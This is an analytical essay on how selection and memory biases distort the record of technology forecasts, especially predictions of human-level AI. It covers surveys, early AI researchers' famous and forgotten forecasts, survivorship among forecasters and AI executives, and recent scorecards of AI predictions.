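| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2056 | 2051–2062 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |

AI Impacts describes the dates predicted in surveys as roughly zero to two decades later than those in statements. It concludes that the ways people state and record predictions probably make publicly predicted dates too early by less than a decade. This effect is smaller than the about two decades that AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) allows for optimists entering the field.

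The evidence for even this rough figure is thin. Kruel's interviews count as both a survey and a set of statements, so two rows partly compare the same answers with themselves. The largest gap, for Bainbridge, depends on very few statements. AGI-09 is the only fairly clean comparison, and its gap is seven years. Counting from 2009, the survey's year, AI was 24 years away in the statements and 31 years away in the survey, about 1.3 times as far. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's two to three years would give 2.6 to 3.9 years.

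The true gap could be larger, because surveys often ask for the year by which AI is as likely as not to exist, while a public speaker may give a later year by which they are confident it will exist.

An older comparison suggests a stronger effect. The collection's six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away. But in 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and according to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also finds that the early statements were optimistic but the larger early survey was not.

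Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come, and that skeptics may have had less motivation to write about it. But most of the six predictions came before the survey, and many researchers had become more cautious by the early 1970s, which may explain part of the gap.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of speaking in public, because the speakers and the survey respondents are different people and may have held different beliefs. They also answered different questions, and the format of a question can change the answers substantially. In the 2023 survey, researchers randomly assigned to name the year in which AI would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task put it 17 years away, while those assigned to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than AI Impacts' estimate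 of the combined effect of all the publication biases.

A better test would be to ask executives who have publicly predicted a date for AGI to predict one anonymously in the same month, using the same definition. If their anonymous dates were later, the difference could not come from comparing different people. However, they might still repeat their public dates to be consistent.

### Who answers surveys

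Surveys also miss the predictions of people who decline to answer. When Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked AI experts for dates, one conference speaker replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought it ignored the failure of all work in AI. To test whether the absence of such skeptics skewed the results, they picked 28 people who had not answered and pressed them by personal email. Three responded, and their dates were not noticeably later than everyone else's. But the 25 who still did not answer may have included the firmest skeptics.

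Later surveys compared larger groups of respondents and non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had a response rate of 21 percent and found only small differences between the two groups in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that respondents were cited less than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics.

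The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of the people whose addresses worked. Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference they found. The survey therefore underrepresents industry, where most of today's AI insiders work.

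Few of the characteristics checked were clearly related to people's dates. The main exception was that respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected AI that could do every task 11 years earlier than the rest. People with this background were also only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person. They made up about 39 percent of those who answered the question and gave a region, so their true share would be about 46 percent. Correcting for this would move the average date less than a year earlier.

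Differences in opinion are harder to check. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She pointed out that about 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end, which would be surprising if the subject deterred many people. In 2024, the survey team had also asked people who declined to take part why they had declined. Only twelve answered, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

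Grace was mainly defending the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI. The median is the same among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of AI, so it can't be due to people with a special interest in the subject.

Her arguments support the dates less strongly. A high completion rate is weak evidence about the more than 80 percent of invited researchers who never opened the survey. But only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when AI would match or surpass humans at every task. Even if all of them gave the earliest dates in the sample, removing them would shift the median only to the current 54th percentile. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have moved the survey's dates much, though less committed respondents could still have differed from those who ignored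 the invitation.

### Predictions about cultured meat

Many public predictions about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, have already come due. Dullaghan collected 273 predictions in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. Of these, 186 came from a 2021 article in the magazine *Mother Jones*, which had gathered them mainly from cultured-meat companies. Another 11 came from a list by ACE, and Dullaghan found the other 76 himself. By Dullaghan's January 2022 update, 90 had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on the market.

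The researcher Anders Sandberg suggested on Twitter that pessimists about cultured meat had not made predictions. They may have thought the technology impossible or irrelevant and not responded when asked, or found the timescale too uncertain to name a date. If they had publicly predicted that cultured meat would not be on sale by the dates in question, they would have been right. Seventy such predictions would have evened the record at 80 right and 80 wrong, but nobody knows how many people held that view without saying so.

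Forecasts made by asking people directly can also be skewed. In 2022, Rethink Priorities, the research group that published Dullaghan's work, produced a cultured-meat forecast from a small group of forecasters. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports that two reviewers thought this forecast was probably too pessimistic, partly because of an error in units and the way the researchers combined the estimates.

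Silent pessimists need to be included when estimating what the whole industry believed, but not when judging a new date from a cultured-meat executive, who has also chosen to speak. The record of earlier speakers must still include any executives who said publicly that cultured meat would not be ready by a certain year. Leaving them out would make insiders appear less accurate than they were.

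## Which predictions are remembered: famous failures and forgotten caution

Later writers may repeat a recorded prediction or forget it. If they are more likely to repeat a failed prediction than a successful one, insiders will look less accurate than they were.

Suppose that a share f of all recorded predictions failed, that people remember each failure with probability r, and that they remember each success with probability s. The failure rate among remembered predictions is then

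f·r / (f·r + (1 − f)·s)

In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, 60 failed and 40 succeeded. If people remember 30 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the successes, they remember 18 failures and 2 successes. The failure rate is then 90 percent among the predictions they remember, compared with 60 percent among all 100.

Only the ratio of r to s affects the result. In this case the true odds of failure are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and people are six times as likely to remember a failure as a success, so the odds of failure among remembered predictions are 9 to 1. An outsider who finds that 90 percent of remembered predictions failed can work backward to the true rate only by assuming a value for the ratio of r to s.

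| How many times likelier people are to remember a failure than a success | True failure rate if 90% of remembered predictions failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 31% |

Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for technology predictions. The early history of AI gives some idea of the direction, because we can compare the famous predictions with what other researchers thought at the time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the originals of many early predictions and read them in context. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions from those years.

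### Simon's twenty years

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would one day manage corporations, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he used the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that even if machines could do every job, people would keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest.

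*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes an example from Simon. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI, but other parts of the essay suggest that he was predicting something close to it. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs, but it doesn't limit what machines can do. Simon also expected machines to be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He wrote that it would be surprising if nobody duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. His main reservation was that engineers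 were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs. Quoting the famous sentence alone therefore misrepresents his view of future employment more than his timeline.

It also leaves out the predictions he got right, which anyone scoring the whole essay would count along with the failures. Langlois calls the essay "somewhat neglected" and finds that its predictions hold up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI research.

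Simon's chess prediction needs less correction. It comes from a talk he wrote with Allen Newell and delivered in 1957. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), *Operations Research* published the talk in early 1958. Besides the chess title, Simon predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

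Simon also meant the forecast seriously. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon still stood by it with three years to go. According to Langlois, Simon maintained in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which is the most famous of the four and the easiest to check.

### The *Life* magazine quotation

Darrach's *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Writers still use the quotation as an example of early hype.

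Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, according to Daniel Crevier, and wrote a long rebuttal, according to Pamela McCorduck. Muehlhauser cites both historians of AI. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that Darrach wrote about watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

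The article also contains errors. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate straight corridors.

Some evidence also counts against Minsky's account. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. Minsky had been optimistic before 1970. In 1961, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

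Those dates are still much later than the one in *Life*. In 1964, Burck reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways. If the *Life* quotation is genuine, then between 1967 and 1970 Minsky cut his estimate from decades to at most eight years, while other researchers were becoming more cautious.

The delay ratio depends heavily on which quotation is used. Suppose that human-level AI arrives 75 years after each statement, and that a generation is 25 years. Minsky's 1967 statement then has a ratio of 3, while the *Life* quotation has a ratio of more than 9, even using the upper end of its range. An outsider building a reference class should use the 1967 statement, which Minsky published himself, and leave out the *Life* quotation.

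### Early forecasts that were as optimistic as reported

Even without the doubtful quotations, the early AI researchers do not look cautious. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of about 13 to 30, provided that people built one within the next century. In 1962, he guessed that machines would cause an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970, he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

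Arthur Samuel of IBM is a more useful example because he did not have a reputation for hype. He had programmed a computer to learn checkers so well that it consistently beat him. Burck described him as close to the center of opinion in the field, with no illusions about the difficulties ahead. Even so, in 1964 Samuel predicted that within twenty years researchers would have solved the basic problems of getting computers to learn from experience and converse with people.

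In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, the draft of a talk, Samuel (1983) reviewed these predictions a year before they were due. He found that most of his forecasts about computing in general had come true, including the widespread use of small personal computers that could also connect to central databases. But he had "completely missed the mark" on AI, and thought his predictions about it were nearly as far from being realized as when he had made them.

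Samuel reviewed successes and failures from the same paper, so his result depends less on which predictions later writers chose to quote. He is only one forecaster, but his record suggests that AI researchers with moderate reputations also gave dates that were too early, and that computer scientists predicted computing in general more accurately than AI, a difference that a list of failed AI predictions can't show.

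### Forgotten caution

Readers of *Fortune* in 1964 would have known that AI researchers disagreed. Burck discussed Simon, Newell and Minsky under the heading "The optimistic extremists". He also quoted John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who compared AI researchers to pioneers who had tested their axes on twigs at the edge of a new continent that might be "two light-years across". The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that anybody would soon program human emotions and drives into a computer.

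Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also had reservations. He said in 1961 that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later, he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb. But he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

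At the 1961 discussion where Shannon spoke, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, to be more optimistic. Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser uses the exchange to show that prominent optimists failed to convince some people, including some who knew less about the subject.

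*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 15 years in which people and computers would work in close partnership, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

McCarthy gave a similarly wide range for AI. In 1977, he told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years" and require conceptual breakthroughs. Muehlhauser found no earlier source for this range, but McCarthy had already given it to Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, in April 1972. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1973) said that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program that would probably produce it within a specific time.

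McCarthy may have been less cautious earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's initial expectations were close to Simon's and Minsky's.

A prediction like McCarthy's, that AI would take between five and 500 years, cannot be listed as a failure until 500 years have passed. A collector who reduces each range to its midpoint would record his as about 250 years, which hides the possibility of AI in five.

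The best evidence of forgotten caution is a 1972 poll of computer scientists published in Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). About 59 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 50 years, and the rest expected them later. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives little information about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

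In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) put the median answer to Michie's survey at 50 years, further ahead than in almost all later surveys. She counted 63 respondents, while MIRI's original collection held eleven other predictions from before 1980. She argued that if the two groups disagreed, the other eleven would be the outliers.

About 59 percent of the respondents still turned out to be too optimistic, since they expected a computer with adult human intelligence within fifty years of the poll and none existed by 2022. This is a useful estimate of the failure rate because nobody chose the respondents for their mistakes. An estimate based on the famous dates for human-level AI from the 1950s and 1960s would be close to 100 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the poll came later and also counts people who expected AI only in the distant future.

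AI researchers remained fairly cautious for years afterward. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and MIRI's collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The hype of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate specialists in narrow fields. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned against raising expectations too high. That year, Minsky and others told *Fortune* that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques.

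It is therefore wrong to claim that AI researchers have always said human-level AI was twenty years away. Even this record leaves out the many early researchers who published no date.

### Pessimists who became famous for being wrong

People also remember pessimistic predictions that turned out to be wrong. The physicist Lord Kelvin is still known for dismissing airplanes, and Ernest Rutherford, also a physicist, for dismissing atomic energy. Far fewer people can name someone who correctly said that a technology would not arrive by a certain year, since nothing happened to make the prediction interesting.

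Failed pessimism can therefore look typical even when it is rare. Suppose only 20 of 100 reverse predictions fail, and people remember 30 percent of the failures and 1 percent of the successes. By the same formula, about 88 percent of the reverse predictions they remember will be failures.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became known for criticizing AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser found that some historians thought Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that AI researchers had been right to ignore him, while others thought he had been right about a lot. Muehlhauser expected to agree with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged that its objections to the AI methods of the 1960s were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

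Dreyfus's imprecise language may have harmed his reputation. He often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus's report and often misrepresented it when they did.

RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) cites both Simon's twenty-year prediction and Dreyfus's 1965 remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". It quotes the remark after saying that many early arguments against AI failed as technology advanced, but acknowledges that the remark was true when Dreyfus made it. The remark only describes the programs of the time, as did Burck's similar statement in 1964 that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. Counting Dreyfus's remark as a failed prediction would make his record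 look worse than it was.

Other stories about pessimists who turned out to be wrong have no clear source. In his 1983 draft, Samuel wrote that the mathematician John von Neumann had insisted until his death that a computer would never need more than 1,000 words of memory, but he did not say where or when von Neumann had said this. A reference class should not include this prediction unless someone finds it in von Neumann's own writing or in a record from the time.

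### How people compile collections of bad predictions

Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's book *The Experts Speak* (1984) collects statements from many fields that turned out to be wrong, and websites such as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions do the same for AI. These collections exclude successes, so s is zero in the formula, and a list of a thousand failures could come from 1,100 predictions or from 100,000.

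Compilers may also copy a prediction without its context or original date. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on a website about failed AI predictions, quotes Simon's sentence about "any work" without the passage on comparative advantage. Citing a later book by Simon, it dates the prediction to 1965 and its deadline to 1985. Simon had already made the prediction in 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. RealClearHistory also uses the later date. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between original and secondary sources on AI forecasts, and noted that MIRI's compilers had worked on much of their collection without seeing the originals.

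Checking the originals would correct mistakes like these, but it would not restore the successful predictions that compilers left out.

### What fame can and cannot distort

Fame can make errors look larger as well as more common. In the invented case at the start of this section, 60 of 100 predictions failed. Suppose 30 of the technologies took 1.5 times as long as promised, 20 took twice as long, 10 took four times as long and the other 40 arrived on time. Suppose also that people remember 3 of the 30 smallest failures, 6 of the 20 medium ones and 9 of the 10 largest. They then remember 18 failures, as before, along with 2 successes.

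The average delay ratio is 1.65 for all 100 predictions, but about 2.7 for the 20 that people remember. An outsider who multiplies a three-year prediction by the average ratio would get about five years using the full record and more than eight using only the remembered cases.

People may keep repeating a doubtful quotation because it is famous, but a documented error is real however famous it becomes. Simon published his chess forecast and repeated it in 1964, and the technology took almost four times as long as he had predicted. His case shows that a leading insider can be badly wrong about his own field, however many accurate predictions people have forgotten. This refutes the claim that insiders' knowledge guarantees accurate dates, but it doesn't show how often insiders are wrong or by how much.

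Estimating those figures requires predictions that someone gathered before the outcomes were known. A researcher could score every dated forecast in several years of an old trade magazine and count how often later writers quoted each one. This would give estimates of r and s, as well as a failure rate that does not depend on memory.

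## Judging forecasters by their successes

The reverse mistake is to start from people whose bold predictions came true and conclude that they are good forecasters. On the podcast Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt recalled that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two, so he had to remind her of the other 13. Levitt thinks people whose wild predictions come true have a strong incentive to keep mentioning them, while hardly anyone gains from bringing up other people's misses. AI executives are partly an exception, since their critics compile their misses.

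### Risky bets and surviving companies

Jerker Denrell, a professor of organizational behavior, set out the general argument in 2003. According to Krakovsky (2004), he thought of it at a seminar about entrepreneurs who had started several companies. The presenter said that they were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that a person would also need these traits to fail spectacularly, because a persuasive founder who sticks with a bad idea loses a lot of money.

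Companies that take large risks tend to do very well or very badly, while cautious companies stay near the average. The ones that do very badly close or change course, and little is then known about what they tried. Risky practices can therefore look beneficial among the companies that remain, even if they don't improve performance overall.

Suppose 100 companies make a risky bet and another 100 make a cautious one. Of the risky companies, 20 gain $50 million each and 80 lose $12.5 million each. Of the cautious companies, half gain $5 million each and half lose $5 million each. Both groups average zero. But if every company that loses more than $10 million closes, the survivors are the 20 risky companies that gained $50 million each and all 100 cautious companies. A researcher who studies only the survivors will conclude that the risky bet is worth $50 million.

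Companies that business books hold up as models often disappoint afterward. Imperial College London's *What business leaders can learn from challenging the notions of luck* reports that in one set of these companies, 16 had failed and 23 were underperforming five years after the books were published, and only five of the others had stayed excellent in any way. The group as a whole did worse than the norm. Pure luck in their earlier results would explain a fall back to the norm but not below it, so the books may also have favored companies that took large risks.

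### Why a correct bold prediction can be a bad sign

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) extends the argument to forecasters, using a formal model to show that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a worse forecaster than someone who misses it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a promising signal predict them often and are sometimes right.

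A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the success of new products is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a hit is any product that scores above 2. About 2.3 percent of products are hits. Forecasters see a signal equal to the product's true score plus random noise that varies as much as the scores do. Half the variance in the signal is then noise, so the best forecast is half the signal. A careful forecaster makes that forecast, while an overreacting one predicts a score equal to the signal.

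| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all products | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Share of hits predicted in advance | 6% | 63% |
| Share of predicted hits that turn out to be hits | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster predicts ten times as many of the actual hits as one who doesn't overreact, but his average error is about 40 percent larger and most of the hits he predicts never happen. If only 10 of 100 forecasters overreact, they will still make up slightly more than half of the people who predicted a typical hit.

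Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found a similar reversal in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", took the same forecasts and added 2.5 to each. The first forecaster's average error over all outcomes was 0.64, and the extremist's was 2.51. But the extremist did better over roughly the highest 5 percent of outcomes, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

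*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who knows that people will check his record only after a catastrophe has a reason to exaggerate the chance of one. If the catastrophe does not happen, nobody looks at the forecast.

Lerch and colleagues show that an evaluator can avoid this bias by grouping cases by what people forecast instead of what happened. For technology dates, the evaluator would take everyone who predicted arrival within five years and count how many were right. The bias arises when the evaluator starts from a technology that arrived and looks for people who predicted it.

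### The *Wall Street Journal* forecasters

Denrell and Fang tested the model in two laboratory experiments and on real economic forecasts. In the laboratory, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, according to Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

The real forecasts came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asked roughly 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. Fang examined seven consecutive surveys. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

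Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last survey and was one of the few forecasters to expect high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

Sohn may be a poor example of a forecaster with a single hit. Loyola Marymount University's *Media Expertise* reports that Bloomberg News named him one of the five most accurate forecasters in the country in 2001, before the study's data begin. According to the National Association of Realtors, the *Journal* also listed him first among five economists it congratulated in its review of forecasts for 2024. But a university's publicity page lists a professor's successes and omits rankings like 43rd and 49th. If rankings were pure luck, a member of a 55-person panel would have about a 27 percent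 chance of reaching the top five at least three times in 20 years.

A post on the finance site Daily Speculations raises two objections to Denrell and Fang's study. The author wonders why they used data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, rather than more years or later ones. He also objects to their measure, which is how often each economist's forecast and the outcome were both more than 20 percent away from the panel's average. This measure had a correlation of 0.53 with the economist's average error, which he says would arise by chance.

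The first objection is serious because three years contain few independent surprises, and the same surprise affects every economist on the panel. The second is partly right, since anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will tend to have both more extreme hits and larger errors. That is close to what the model predicts, so the practical lesson that hits do not identify accurate forecasters still holds. But the second objection weakens the claim that these economists had poor judgment, because they could have had other reasons for making extreme forecasts.

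Incentives are one such reason. Denrell says he chose these data because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce studied the same panel's interest rate and exchange rate forecasts and found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than forecasters employed by financial institutions. An independent forecaster may gain more from one famous success than he loses from several misses that people forget.

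The result also depends on extreme outcomes staying rare. If the average product in the example above now scored 2 instead of 0, and the careful forecaster kept using the old average, his average error would rise to 1.05, above the overreacting forecaster's, which would stay at 0.80. Defenders of bold AI forecasters could argue that AI progress has changed in this way, and that cautious experts have been relying on an outdated average.

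### Have the people who took AI seriously earned trust?

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) argues for trusting one group of forecasters. In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He was surprised that most conversations were about risks from AI, and wrote a Vox article worrying that the movement was taking a wrong turn. He now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

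Matthews remembers meeting Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic and largely created the field that studies how neural networks work internally. He also met Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Matthews argues that they bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important and were right.

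Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that Matthews calls very accurate, although they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

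Matthews calls his trust in the group a "blunt heuristic," notes that its members disagree widely, and does not claim that they were right about everything. He is still extremely skeptical of predictions that the economy will grow 30 percent a year, but he no longer dismisses them outright.

He singled out the people worried about AI in 2015, before the outcome, and bet his own reputation against them, so he did not choose them because they had succeeded. This makes his change of mind more reasonable than if he had discovered the group last year. But many small groups were making bold claims about the future in 2015. If twenty of them had each bet on a different technology with a 5 percent chance of success, there would have been a 64 percent chance that at least one was right. Someone who picks out the winning group afterward should take the other nineteen into account.

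Matthews's examples from within the group are more heavily selected. He admits he does not remember everyone he spoke to, and the three people he recalls all became prominent. By his own account, Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working full time on AI safety in 2015. Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner are not among the people he recalls meeting at the conference. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of selection that can mislead in such cases: looking only at successes, and then picking successes that share the feature of interest. A complete test would follow everyone who attended the conference, including people who worked on AI and achieved little.

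### The Extropians and other futurists

Matthews himself offers the Extropians, a 1990s online group of technology enthusiasts, as a counterexample. In 1995, seven of them, including the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, gave their best guesses about future technologies. Matthews cites Maxwell Tabarrok's review of these guesses and describes them as a case of such speculation "going badly wrong".

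The two groups also overlap. Tabarrok's *A double feature on the Extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Minsky as prominent members. Tabarrok was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk had already appeared on their forum in 1996. If a good record is a reason to trust a whole community, its earlier record should count too. An outsider who starts the count in 2015 leaves out predictions from people who helped found that community.

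Choosing forecasters by a fixed rule avoids some of these problems. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's warning not to "just select on those who are famous" for getting some big things right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. He found their overall record quite bad, a less favorable verdict than Karnofsky's, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Wikipedia's list still favors famous people. To the extent that they became famous for their successes, futurists as a whole would have done even worse.

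The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided selecting for successful predictions by recruiting his forecasters before they made their predictions. Beginning in 1988, he asked nearly 300 experts to predict political developments around the world, and he scored about 80,000 of their predictions. Freakonomics reported that the experts did a little better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted no change.

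### Do many correct forecasts answer the objection?

Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. More hits aren't enough to show skill either, since the least accurate analyst in the *Wall Street Journal* data had six. Judging a forecaster's skill requires knowing how many forecasts they made in total and how the others turned out.

Cotra's and Wildeford's predictions are better evidence in this respect. Both made their forecasts before the year began, and Matthews reports their errors as well as their successes. But he already trusted their judgment, and he does not compare them with everyone else in the community who made predictions for 2025.

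Many correct forecasts about AI may also have the same cause. If progress is fast, benchmark scores, investment and the number of users are all likely to beat expectations. The number of independent forecasts to which n related ones are equivalent is approximately

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count for about two.

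Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, provides a longer list. It runs to 165 pages and predicts AGI by 2027. A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of its main predictions:

| Grade | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outpacing college graduates in knowledge work; growth in effective computing power; the rise in investment |
| Wrong | Open-source models falling away |
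| Open | AGI by 2027; a formal US government AGI project |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion; superintelligence giving a decisive advantage |

The predictions that were on track are evidence in Aschenbrenner's favor. They include the pace of computing power and investment, which much of his argument for AGI depends on. But his predicted date for AGI, which outsiders most want to check, is still unresolved.

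*How did Leopold do* (2026), a March evaluation graded mostly by Claude, describes revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. He was too optimistic about revenue, while Cotra and Wildeford were too pessimistic. Matthews nevertheless uses all three as evidence in favor of the same community.

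In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that eight of Aschenbrenner's concrete predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight other predictions had failed. Most of the failed predictions were political, such as a voluntary merger of AI laboratories and a coalition of democracies. This suggests that Aschenbrenner understands technology better than politics, though a grader who sorts predictions after seeing the outcomes can make the split look cleaner than it was. His record can look like three right and one wrong or eight of each, depending on the scorer's rules.

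### AI executives as survivors

Today's AI executives have also been selected for success. Journalists ask the heads of leading laboratories when AGI will arrive, but have little reason to ask the founder of an AI company that closed. Companies also select internally, since, as Krakovsky notes, they tend to promote managers who perform well and remove those who do not.

Suppose 100 people start AI companies. Half expect fast progress and spend heavily on computing power, while the other half expect slow progress and save their money. If progress is fast, 20 of the first group and 5 of the second still lead important companies ten years later. If it is slow, the numbers are reversed. Either way, 80 percent of the surviving leaders were right about the speed of progress, although only half of the original founders were. The survivors would have an impressive record even if all 100 had chosen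 their view by tossing a coin.

This selection also makes executives agree more than the original founders did. If progress is fast, 80 percent of the survivors will have expected fast progress, so a journalist who interviews five of them will hear mostly the same view. The five interviews are not independent confirmations of that view, because people who disagreed with it are less likely to be interviewed.

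The executives' record of 80 percent could also reflect skill. Founders who expected fast progress may have had good reasons, including a better understanding of the technology. To tell skill from luck, an outsider also needs the dates given by founders whose companies closed. Researchers can still score those dates if they are about the technology rather than the company's own product, because another company may have delivered the technology.

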